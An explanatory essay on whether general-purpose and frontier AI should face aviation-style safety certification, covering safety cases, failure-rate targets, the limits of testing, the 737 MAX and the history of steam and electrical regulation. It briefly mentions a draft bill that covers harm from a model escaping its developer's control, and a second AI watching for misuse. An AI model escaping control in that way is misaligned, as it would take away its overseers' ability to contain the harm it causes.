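# Should general-purpose AI be held to the standard of safety certification?

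## The dispute and the terms it uses

Safety certification keeps a hazardous product out of use until an authorised body has accepted the evidence that it is safe enough. Airliners, nuclear reactors and many medical devices go through it. General-purpose AI systems, which can do tasks as different as drafting a contract and debugging a program, mostly do not. People disagree about whether they should, partly because they compare AI with different things and partly because they use the same words in different senses.

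A manufacturer with a new airliner needs a type certificate, an approval of the design, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. Under the U.S. Code, the head of the FAA issues the certificate after finding that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the minimum standards. Under the *Issue of type certificate* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the applicant first submits the design, with test reports and computations that show compliance, and the FAA examines them. In a modern fly-by-wire airliner, computers turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the wing and tail surfaces, so the FAA also has to accept the flight-control software, and the programmers' confidence in it is not enough.

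American law does not require a company that has just trained a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its day, to get permission before releasing it. The company runs its own tests and decides. An executive order of June 2026 expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models, according to *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. Several states impose duties on large developers, but those described in *New York RAISE Act*, a news report by The Paypers, do not include obtaining permission. Developers must publish safety plans, report incidents and, in Illinois, undergo audits. They may have less freedom in practice than the law suggests. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the Trump administration's AI framework, unpublished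 when he wrote in October, a "de facto" licensing system.

### The two arguments

Two arguments, one from precedent and one from the stakes, account for most of the dispute. Their premises follow, including those that usually go unstated.

Argument A, against the certification bar:

- A1. General-purpose AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, computers, operating systems and the internet.
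- A2. Nobody had to certify those technologies as safe before people could use them.
- A3. Society did well out of them all the same.
- A4. It is unfair to hold a new technology to a bar that others of its kind never had to clear.
- Conclusion: certification is an unfair bar for general-purpose AI.

Argument B, for a bar at least that high:

- B1. The more severe and the less reversible a failure would be, the higher the standard of proof that it will not happen.
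- B2. AI might cause a global catastrophe, that is, very many deaths worldwide and at the limit human extinction.
- B3. Society already demands certification where the worst failure is far smaller, such as the loss of one airliner.
- Conclusion: the bar for AI must be at least as high as certification.

People tend to leave out premises A4 and B3, but neither conclusion follows without them. The other premises in the two lists conflict little. Someone can believe that AI is a general-purpose technology, that earlier ones went uncertified and turned out well, and that AI might nonetheless cause a global catastrophe. The two sides disagree about whether the standard should depend on the kind of technology AI is or on the worst thing it might do.

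Published positions are more qualified than this. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, take a position close to Argument A. They class AI with electricity and the internet and reject licences for powerful models, but they accept strict rules for high-consequence uses. On the other side, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that frontier developers should adopt the methods of safety-critical engineering, which deals with systems whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. They hold that frontier AI fits that definition "in some deployment contexts". This claim is weaker than B2 and does not depend on any view about human extinction.

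### Assurance, certification, safety case, audit

*Assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system is acceptably safe or has some other stated property. It comes in degrees, and a developer can build a good deal of it without a regulator's involvement.

*Certification* is an authorised body's formal acceptance, normally before use, that a product meets a safety standard for a stated use. A developer can have assurance without a certificate, or a certificate without assurance. Feakins, Habli and Morgan warn of "paper safety", where a safety document becomes a bureaucratic exercise and is approved without anyone having thought harder about the hazards. *Certification-grade assurance* is the standard society expects of its most critical systems. It combines a target for tolerable risk, evidence from development and independent approval before use.

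A *safety case* is a way of setting assurance out so that somebody else can check it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as an argument, laid out in steps and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular "operational context", which means roughly the setting in which people will use it. The burden of proof sits with the developer, because the reader is to presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces. Their sketch for an imaginary frontier model shows the parts:

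- The scope describes the model and its setting. Anyone with a free online account can use it, and a second AI system watches for misuse.
- The objective is a level of risk that the model must stay below.
- The argument is that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried, because it falls short of a list of dangerous abilities.
- The evidence includes test results, reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how much more capable later modifications might make it.

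Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be good enough, even for near-term systems. Feakins and colleagues object more fundamentally, arguing that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on the moment of release, whereas in aerospace or nuclear power the case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine's safety depends on engineering decisions made throughout its development as well as on passing its tests.

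Safety cases and certification can exist without each other. A developer may write a safety case solely for its own board, and a regulator may certify a product for meeting fixed design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally meant this kind of certification before safety cases appeared there.

In an *audit*, someone other than the people who did the work checks whether their claims are true or whether they followed the rules. The auditor reports a finding, and what happens next depends on who receives it. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, a third-party auditor might review the safety case, and a board or regulator then makes the decision. So even if an auditor reports that a developer broke its own safety policy, the developer can still sell the model unless a law or contract attaches a consequence to that finding.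 By contrast, a product stays out of use if a certifying body refuses to certify it.

### General-purpose technology, general-purpose AI, frontier AI

A *general-purpose technology* is one that people use across most of the economy. *General-purpose AI* is an AI model or system that can do many different tasks and was not built for one stated use. "General-purpose" refers to how widely a technology is used in the first term and to the range of a single system in the second. A prototype that could do any office job, but that only a few people had tried, would be general-purpose AI but not yet a general-purpose technology.

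Range matters for certification because certifiers normally judge a product against its purpose. The airworthiness rules in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) require each installed item to be "of a kind and design appropriate to its intended function". That test is clear for an altimeter, but it is hard to name the intended function of a model that one customer uses to write poems and another uses to look for weaknesses in a bank's software. Buhl and colleagues think this difficulty is manageable, at least for safety cases, because the "operational context" can be as broad as release to the general public for open-ended use. The safety case then has to cover all of that use.

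*Frontier AI* is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. Buhl and colleagues describe it as systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced systems", and they note that the term has its critics. Because the term is relative, a model at the frontier in spring may be well behind it by winter without becoming less capable or dangerous. A law that covers "frontier AI" and a law that covers models with certain dangerous abilities would at first apply to much the same systems, then to increasingly different ones.

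### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

In aviation, "catastrophic" has a fixed meaning that covers smaller events than an outsider might expect. The FAA's rule defines a *catastrophic failure condition* as one that would result in "multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane". This is the highest grade of severity, above "hazardous" and "major", so the rule has no separate grade for larger losses, such as a thousand aircraft.

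Writers on AI use "catastrophic" for something larger than the aviation sense, but they disagree on how much larger. Buhl and colleagues put catastrophic risk at the scale of tens of thousands of lives, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. B2 includes harms up to extinction. Draft legislation can set a much lower threshold. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft from the AI developer Anthropic under which a court could halt a model over a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Fifty people is fewer than a mid-sized airliner carries. Because the thresholds vary so widely, any argument that carries the word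 "catastrophic" from one document to another needs checking. "Catastrophic failure condition" is the safe phrase for the aviation sense, and "global catastrophe" for the harm in B2.

A global catastrophe differs from an air crash in kind as well as size. After an air crash, investigators can find the cause and regulators can change the rules for every other aircraft. The FAA's 2024 rule, for example, responds to accidents and incidents in service, and to recommendations from accident investigators that go back to 1999. A crash is irreversible for the people on board, but the aviation system survives and can be made safer. After a global catastrophe, there might be nobody able to find the cause or change the rules. This is most of what "irreversible" adds to "severe" in B1.

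### How much risk, and how strong a proof

Talk of a "bar" for AI conflates two things. *Tolerable risk* is how much risk society will accept in return for the benefits. The *evidence standard* is how strong, complete and independently checked the proof must be that the actual risk is no greater than that.

Aviation law answers them in different provisions. On tolerable risk, the FAA ties the permitted likelihood of a failure to its severity. A major failure condition must be "remote", so it may happen several times over the life of a number of aircraft of one type. A hazardous one must be "extremely remote", so it may happen a few times over the life of all aircraft of that type. A catastrophic one must be "extremely improbable", so it is not expected to happen at all during the life of all aircraft of that type, and no single failure may cause it. The FAA's older guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A*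 (1988), described the principle as an inverse relationship between probability and severity.

What counts as proof is a separate question. For the flight controls, the FAA wants the applicant to show "by analysis, test, or both" that the aircraft can fly on and land safely after any single failure, except for jams, which have a separate requirement. For flutter and similar instabilities, the acceptable means include wind-tunnel tests, ground vibration tests, flight tests and any other means the agency finds necessary. A safety target can be adequate when the evidence for meeting it is not, and vice versa. One recommendation behind the 2024 rule came from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. The board wanted the FAA's engineers to ensure that applicants identify and justify the assumptions, data and analytical techniques in their safety assessments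 of new technology. Its concern was the grounds for believing the probabilities, which a stricter target would not have addressed.

A little notation keeps the questions apart. Let *p* be the true chance per year that a system causes some stated harm, and let *p\** be the highest chance that society tolerates. Choosing *p\** answers the question of tolerable risk. But nobody can observe *p* directly, so society also needs a level of confidence, *c*, that the evidence must reach. A system clears the bar when

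confidence that (*p* ≤ *p\**) ≥ *c*.

Buhl and colleagues' sketch supplies a value for the first of these. It treats a probability of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths as unacceptable. Adopting such a threshold is easy, and two developers with the same *p\** can have very different evidence that they meet it. One might report two weeks of in-house testing in which nothing went wrong, while the other gives outside testers full access, publishes its argument and invites people to attack it. A lenient threshold can also be combined with a demand for strong evidence. A space agency might accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing an experimental rocket and still insist on excellent evidence that the chance is no higher.

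In practice *c* is seldom a number, and it may be hard to reach at all. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is neither a useful class of similar past events nor a precise model on which to base estimates of AI risk. If they are right, a strict *p\** is easy to announce, but nobody can tell whether a given model meets it.

The distinction matters for both arguments. B1 is a premise about proof, yet the inverse relationship in aviation rules appears to concern tolerable risk, since society accepts a smaller chance of a worse failure. Concluding that *c* should rise as well takes a further step. Some supporters of Argument B might want a tiny *p\** and settle for the best evidence available, while others might keep aviation's *p\** and demand stronger proof because a mistake could not be corrected afterwards. People who cite the internet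 in support of Argument A may think that society should tolerate more risk from a technology that useful, which is a judgement about values. Or they may think that nobody could have proved the internet safe in advance and that nobody can do so for AI either, which is a claim about what testing and analysis can establish.

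## What certification demands and how much it proves

Airliners depend on software that nobody can test for long enough to prove safe, so civil aviation has had to decide what other evidence to accept. Certification-grade assurance combines a safety target, evidence from development and independent approval. The target is the best-known part, but no manufacturer can show by measurement that its new software meets it.

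### Where one in a billion comes from

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the circular that replaced the 1988 guidance, quantifies the rule that worse failures must be rarer, using average probabilities per hour of flight.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Likelihood allowed | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | Any | None |
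| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope, a few people seriously hurt or killed | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ |

British regulators arrived at the strictest figure through their work on Concorde, which began in the 1960s. An appendix to the circular gives their reasoning:

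- They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
- They estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems. That gave the systems a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour.
- They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 systems-related failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

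The regulators took the last step because they had found it impractical to analyse every hazard on an aircraft and compare the total with the budget. It gave engineers a limit they could apply to one hazard at a time. The hundred was an assumption. The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore a rough estimate of how often aircraft crashed some sixty years ago, divided by two round numbers. The FAA has kept the figure because it finds the safety achieved in service acceptable, but it warns that these values are not its goals or expectations for accident rates.

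The figure is less strict than it sounds, because airliners fly so much. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) calculates that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying over 30 years, a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a one-in-ten chance of happening at least once. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have about ten catastrophic failures on average. Each condition on its own would still meet the verbal definition of "extremely improbable", a failure not expected in the life of the type, but the hundred together would not.

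### How engineers reach the number

Engineers check such a figure by analysis, not by flying an aircraft for a billion hours. They begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list what the aircraft and its systems do, ask what would happen if each function failed or misbehaved, and assign each failure a severity class. Then they calculate the probability of each dangerous failure from quantities they can measure.

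The FAA gives an example with two failures, one of which can stay hidden. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a backup device has already failed without anyone noticing, and that the main device fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the two failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Engineers can hope to collect data on failures as common as these two. Multiplying their probabilities gives a combined probability too low for any test to measure directly, but this works only if the failures are independent. Two pumps that share a power supply can stop at the same time, so the product of their individual failure probabilities can't be relied on.

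For this reason the regulations do not rely on multiplying probabilities alone. Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, the designer must assume that any single part will fail on any flight, even a part with a failure rate of one in a trillion, and must ensure that the result is not catastrophic. Failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent count as one. A narrow exception covers failures so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would rule them out, but the applicant may not use probabilities to argue for it.

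The single-failure criterion is older than the numbers, which the FAA introduced in 1982 as aircraft systems grew more complex. The FAA says it meant them to "supplement, not replace" methods based on engineering and operational judgement. An applicant who meets the numerical guideline has supplied "some, but not necessarily sufficient" evidence. A calculated 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates the failure can happen. For catastrophic conditions, a calculation is generally not enough on its own, because the inputs are too uncertain. For very simple and conventional equipment, experienced judgement may be enough without any calculation. The FAA does not ask for the probability that a pilot or mechanic will make a mistake, because it does not think anyone can estimate it.

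### Integrity levels

The arithmetic above covers parts that break, but not design mistakes, each of which is present in every copy of the product from the first day. Software has only design faults, because code does not wear out.

Engineers can check a simple device for design mistakes by testing everything it does. The FAA recognizes that testing a complex system exhaustively may be impossible, because nobody can list all the states it might enter, or impractical, because there are too many to test. For these systems it instead accepts *development assurance*, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the implementation. The worse the possible effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work has to be.

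An *integrity level* is a grade that sets how rigorous certification must be. DO-178C, the guidance that the FAA recognises for airborne software, has levels from A to E. SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* links each level to a severity class, from Level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to Level E for software with no effect on safety. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, explains that Level A has the most rigorous objectives and Level E has none.

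Higher levels require more thorough test coverage. At Level C, the developer's tests have to exercise every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Both Level A and Level B require someone other than the author to do more of the checking. These requirements make it harder for a mistake to survive, but they don't measure how often the finished program will fail.

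IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, is widely used in industrial plants. It looks more numerical than DO-178C because it defines four safety integrity levels, each with a band of failure rates. For a safety function that works continuously, the highest level allows between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. But the standard treats software largely as DO-178C does, recommending stricter techniques at higher levels. A plant engineer can calculate whether the sensors and valves fall within the band, but for the code can show that the developers followed the methods the standard associates with it, which is a weaker claim.

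### How much failure-free testing can show

A sceptic might ask why developers do not simply run the software for a long time and see whether it fails. The answer takes one formula. Let *T* be the number of hours of testing, with *c* and *p\** as before, except that *p\** is now a failure rate per hour. Suppose that the software fails at a constant rate and that the tests resemble real use. A program that failed at exactly the rate *p\** would get through *T* hours without a failure with probability e^(−*p\*T*). Testers who want confidence *c* need this probability to be no more than 1 − *c*, or else an inadequate program could too easily pass by luck. After *T* hours without a failure, then, the highest rate that they cannot rule out is

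upper bound = −ln(1 − *c*) / *T*.

At 99% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, divided by the number of failure-free hours. One machine that runs for a year (8,766 hours) without failure therefore gives a bound of about one failure in 1,900 hours. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion hours, testers need 4.6 billion failure-free hours, which would take one machine about 525,000 years and a thousand machines in parallel 525 years. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, gives a consistent figure of 4.61 million failure-free hours for a target of one failure in a million hours. Ashmore thinks even that stretches plausibility.

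The difficulty comes almost entirely from how small the target *p\** is. Lowering the confidence from 99% to 90% only halves the hours of testing needed. Relaxing the target reduces the hours in direct proportion, so a target ten times looser needs a tenth of the hours.

Two 1993 papers made this point about safety-critical software, and both looked for ways around it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a target ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. On average, a test would have to run for about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, before the first failure appeared. They add that such systems are so expensive that a test can rarely use more than ten copies, and that a test stopped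 at the first failure would have very large statistical errors.

Littlewood and Strigini analyzed how much confidence failure-free testing justifies. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for a thousand hours without failing should give even odds that it will last another thousand. The same person would have to watch for a billion hours to justify even odds on a billion more. A shorter test is enough only for someone who was already nearly convinced. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds on a million hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to begin with the belief that the test was meant to establish. Most of the confidence in such a case comes from outside the test, so it matters where it comes from and whether it is deserved.

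### Why clever methods do not close the gap

As developers find and fix faults in a program, each new fault takes longer to appear. If this improvement follows a regular curve, developers might be able to extend the curve to predict the reliability of the final version. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell rapidly, from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. They extended the curve to the level that a flight-control system would need and found that developers would have to remove 23 faults, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find. For the other five programs, the equivalent times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

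Faults that often cause errors show up early, and the ones that remain cause errors only rarely. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years or so of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one, so failure-free hours from before the repair become weaker evidence of reliability.

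Another hope was to use redundancy, which works for hardware. Three teams would write the same program separately, and the aircraft would follow the output that most versions agreed on. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is then about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, it could be as high as 10⁻².

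This argument depends entirely on the versions failing independently, and the evidence is against that. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that the paper describes, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the experimenters ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle, so an input that makes one team's version fail is more likely to make another's fail. Using several versions did improve reliability in such experiments, but by much less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

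Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can show a model of joint failures to be wrong but can never show it to be right at the reliability aircraft need. Suppose two versions of a program fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run them for a century, see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

Small or slow programs are exceptions, because testing them can come close to proof. If a program receives one input a month, and testers can run each case in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would reach the target. Ashmore describes a test set-up that could try every possible input to a small control program within a day. Flight-control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second, is not one of these exceptions, and a system that accepts any text a person might type is even further from being one.

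### What software certification rests on

Even if nobody can measure whether the software meets the target, the FAA can certify it, partly because the target never applied to software in the way outsiders suppose. Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation requirement as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour "excluding software faults". They also quote the DO-178 guidance of the time. Its drafters had considered setting a numerical limit for software errors but decided against it, because they did not think any existing method could estimate the probability of such errors reliably enough.

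Littlewood and Strigini criticized the guidance because, as they read it, it required a very low failure probability, conceded that nobody could prove it, and then accepted a method that fell short. They argued that if the one-in-a-billion figure came from an analysis of the risk to passengers, it should cover every cause of failure, including design faults, because the harm to passengers is the same whatever the cause.

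The FAA relies on the development process, the aircraft's architecture and the industry's experience rather than on a measured failure rate. The process makes mistakes less likely and gives several people the chance to catch them, while the architecture limits the effects of any one mistake. The industry also has decades of experience with similar systems built in similar ways.

DO-178C sets out a long list of objectives for the development process but does not explain why meeting them should make software safe enough. Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct the reasoning as an explicit argument, from conclusions such as "configuration items are identified" up to the claim that the software does its job acceptably safely. They observed that the reasons linking evidence to conclusions are hard to discern, and that the whole argument relies on a separate safety process and on correct system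 requirements. Meeting DO-178C's objectives can give good grounds for thinking that the code meets its requirements, but someone else has to make sure that those requirements are safe.

The more direct solution is to limit what the software can do. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidance for the British nuclear industry that would bar anyone from claiming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. This cap brings the claim closer to what evidence can support. A reactor designer who needs greater reliability has to get it elsewhere in the plant, by adding a separate protection system.

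The service record may be the best evidence, though it accumulates only once products are in use. Ashmore takes the large volume of safety-critical software already in use to show that process-based methods work. The FAA also appeals to experience to defend its combination of fail-safe design, judgement and numbers. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that software certification proves nothing, but it applies only to products that resemble those in the record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Even after ten successes, that leaves a one-in-twelve chance of failure. They also point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so it is unclear which past successes should count.

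Without a known failure rate for software, engineers can end up improving the wrong component. Ashmore describes a system in which software and a mechanical part back each other up, while a third component has no backup. Analysts commonly assume an implausibly low failure rate for the software. The component without a backup then appears to dominate the risk, so engineers focus on improving it. If the software's actual failure rate were one in a hundred, the pair that seemed safe would be the larger danger.

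### Independent approval and the 737 MAX

The FAA lets the applicant choose how to show compliance and encourages early agreement on the method. Its approval covers a particular design, operated and maintained according to approved procedures. Anyone who later modifies the aircraft must determine how the change affects the safety assessment, even if they conclude that the original still holds.

The Boeing 737 MAX went through this process, and the FAA approved it in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a false reading from one sensor caused a new function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

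The ban on catastrophic single failures should have kept MCAS from relying on one sensor, but it applies only to conditions classified as catastrophic, and Boeing had put an unintended activation of MCAS in a lower class. The National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had classified it as "major" in normal flight, assuming that pilots would recognise and correct the problem. Boeing had tested that assumption in a simulator, but without reproducing the sensor fault that would set off MCAS and several warnings at once. The pilots in the two accidents faced all of them together.

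MCAS did what its designers had specified for the reading it received. Checking the code more thoroughly against its requirements would not have prevented the accidents, because those requirements depended on a safety assessment that contained the error. Holloway and Graydon identify this dependence in DO-178C.

Both the analysis and the approval process failed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report, published in September 2020, blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. The agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. According to the committee, Boeing also did not share with the FAA a test result that bore directly on the assumption about pilots. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test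 pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and had found the outcome catastrophic.

The independent check still matters, even though the FAA saw largely what Boeing chose to show it. The same legal power that let the FAA approve the aircraft also let it ground the fleet for about twenty months while Boeing changed the design. Congress then passed a law on aircraft certification, and the FAA followed one of its instructions in a 2024 circular that emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them. Under the circular, applicants who rely on the crew to prevent a disaster should verify that the crew will recognise the warning, and reconsider the design if the crew may not. The accidents do show that an official signature isn't evidence in its own right. Its value depends on whether the people who sign have the information,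 expertise and independence to find what the manufacturer missed or left out.

### What "certification-grade" AI could mean

A demand for certification-grade AI may mean a target like the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a one-in-ten-million chance per year of a mass-casualty event. Setting such a limit can be useful because it forces a developer to say how much risk it is asking others to bear. But by the formula for failure-free testing, demonstrating the limit by observation with 99% confidence would take about 46 million years of operation without such an event. Other statistical methods may or may not do better for AI, but aviation is not a precedent for demanding a measured one-in-a-billion failure rate, because aviation certification does not require that measurement for software.

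People who want general-purpose AI held to the standard of safety certification may be asking for evidence about how it was developed: a systematic search for hazards, more rigorous work where a failure would do more harm, protection against any single failure, and records that an outsider can check. Aviation requires all of this, and developers can provide it without knowing the failure rate. But the aviation software standard DO-178C works only if developers can write down what the software should do and trace the code back to it, and assigning an integrity level requires knowing the worst effect of a malfunction. Both are easier for a flight-control computer than for a general-purpose system, which has no single intended function.

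The point of certification may instead be independent approval. A government could require this for AI without setting a numerical safety target, even while the methods for producing evidence of safety were still poor. It would then have to decide what evidence the approving body should accept. The 737 MAX shows the danger of letting the developer supply both the evidence and most of the people who judge it.

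Demanding proof of a tiny failure probability is open to the objection that such proof is impossible. That objection is weak against demands for hazard analysis, safeguards against single failures and a regulator with the power to refuse approval, because airliners fly with all of these and without the proof.

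## How earlier general-purpose technologies were made safe

Premise A2 of Argument A is that nobody had to certify electricity, computers, operating systems or the internet before people could use them. Steam belongs on the list too, and it has the longest record of accidents and rules. The premise is true of some parts of each technology and false of others.

| Technology | No safety certificate | Checked before use | Who required the check | Timing |
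|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Engines; most factory boilers in the nineteenth century | American passenger steamboats' boilers from 1852; other American boilers after 1907, state by state | Congress, then the states | After thousands of deaths |
| Electricity | The supply of current as such | Wiring, fittings and appliances | Insurers, then building codes and workplace law | After fires and electrocutions |
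| Operating systems | Desktop and server systems | Versions for aircraft, cars and industrial control | Aviation regulators, car makers, plant owners | Mostly before deaths, under rules that already covered the aircraft or plant |
| Internet | Protocols, servers and most software | Modems and other equipment on American telephone lines | The telecommunications regulator | Before any deaths, to protect the telephone network |

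### Steam

James Watt built low-pressure steam engines and opposed higher pressures because he expected boilers to burst. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers soon built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and cheaper to run. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, describes the result in an essay in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Engineers understood engines much better than boilers. They added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. The designers had also assumed that operators would be careful, but Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, describes men who put bricks on the safety valves to raise the pressure, and a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers with four storeys of workers above him.

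American steamboats had the worst early accidents. By an official estimate that Leveson cites, 233 explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Congress first legislated in 1838, but the law gave inspectors no criteria, and their only income was the $5 the boat owner paid for each inspection. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) found no effect of this law on explosions.

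The Act passed by the U.S. Congress in 1852 looks much more like certification. An inspector had to examine every boiler on a passenger steamer before its first use and every year afterwards. The inspector also tested each boiler with pressurized water, at one and a half times the working pressure for high-pressure boilers. No new high-pressure boiler could be rated above a fixed standard, which was 110 pounds per square inch for a typical size. Customs officers could not license a vessel without satisfactory evidence that it complied. The Act prescribed the evidence and required independent approval before use, though it set no target for tolerable risk.

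The 1852 steamboat law seems to have reduced boiler explosions. On the western rivers, Langlois and colleagues put the rate at 0.0079 explosions per million person-miles in 1852 and 0.0022 in 1853. Extending the earlier trend, they estimated that the 1853 rate would have been 0.0095 without the law. The effect disappeared when they repeated the analysis as if the law had started in 1848 or 1850, which makes coincidence less likely. But the rate had been falling for years before 1852, from above 0.02 in the mid-1830s, as builders adopted better gauges and a pump that kept water in the boilers while the boat was stopped. By 1860 the gap was much smaller, with a projected rate of 0.0037 and an actual rate of 0.0022. The law sped up an improvement that boatbuilders had already begun, but eight years of later data are too few to show precisely by how much.

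The 1852 Act did not cover factory boilers, and Britain never made their inspection compulsory in the nineteenth century. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester manufacturers founded an association whose inspectors examined members' boilers. Fairbairn wrote that part of its purpose was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Insurance companies soon offered inspection along with a policy. By 1870, though, fewer than 20,000 of Britain's 100,000 to 200,000 boilers were under independent inspection, and the inspectors had no power to shut down a dangerous one. An insurer could only refuse to renew the policy, and some owners kept the boiler running anyway. Parliament's Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 provided for inquiries after explosions but not for inspections.

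British deaths fell anyway. Land boiler explosions killed about 70 people a year in the 1860s and fewer than 40 in 1885, although the country was using far more steam power. Leveson credits the enforcement of high standards late in the century, but Bartrip's account does not fit that explanation well, because the decline started around 1870, before the Act, and the Act enforced no standards. Bartrip suggests several other causes, including mild steel in place of wrought iron, better riveting, private inspection, and an 1880 law that made employers liable for some injuries. He does not claim to know which mattered most. The case helps supporters of Argument A, since a dangerous technology became safer without compulsory certification, though only after explosions had killed more than 1,400 people in seventy years.

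The United States did worse without compulsory rules. Leveson reports 383 deaths from boiler explosions there in 1905, compared with 14 in Britain. According to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Engineering History*, no state had a legal boiler code in March of that year, when a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) quotes a manager at Hartford Steam Boiler, an inspection and insurance company, who blamed a defect "that was impossible to discover". If he was right, more frequent inspection would not have prevented the explosion, and the remedy had to be a rule about how to build boilers.

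Massachusetts passed a boiler safety law in 1907, over manufacturers' complaints of "needless government interference". The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a national code in 1915, and 49 of the 50 states have since written parts of it into law, according to ASME's history of the code. Volunteer engineers still write the rules, which states then make compulsory. Nuclear plant components now take up 12 of the code's 28 books. Ordinary boilers also have to meet the code, whether they heat a school or drive a mill.

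### Electricity

Insurers acted on electrical safety before governments did, because they paid for the fires. At the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, fires kept breaking out in the Palace of Electricity, and the city's fire insurers called in an electrical inspector, William Merrill, according to the encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. The next year Merrill opened a testing laboratory with two employees, $350 of equipment and the support of two fire insurers' organisations, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. It became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL.

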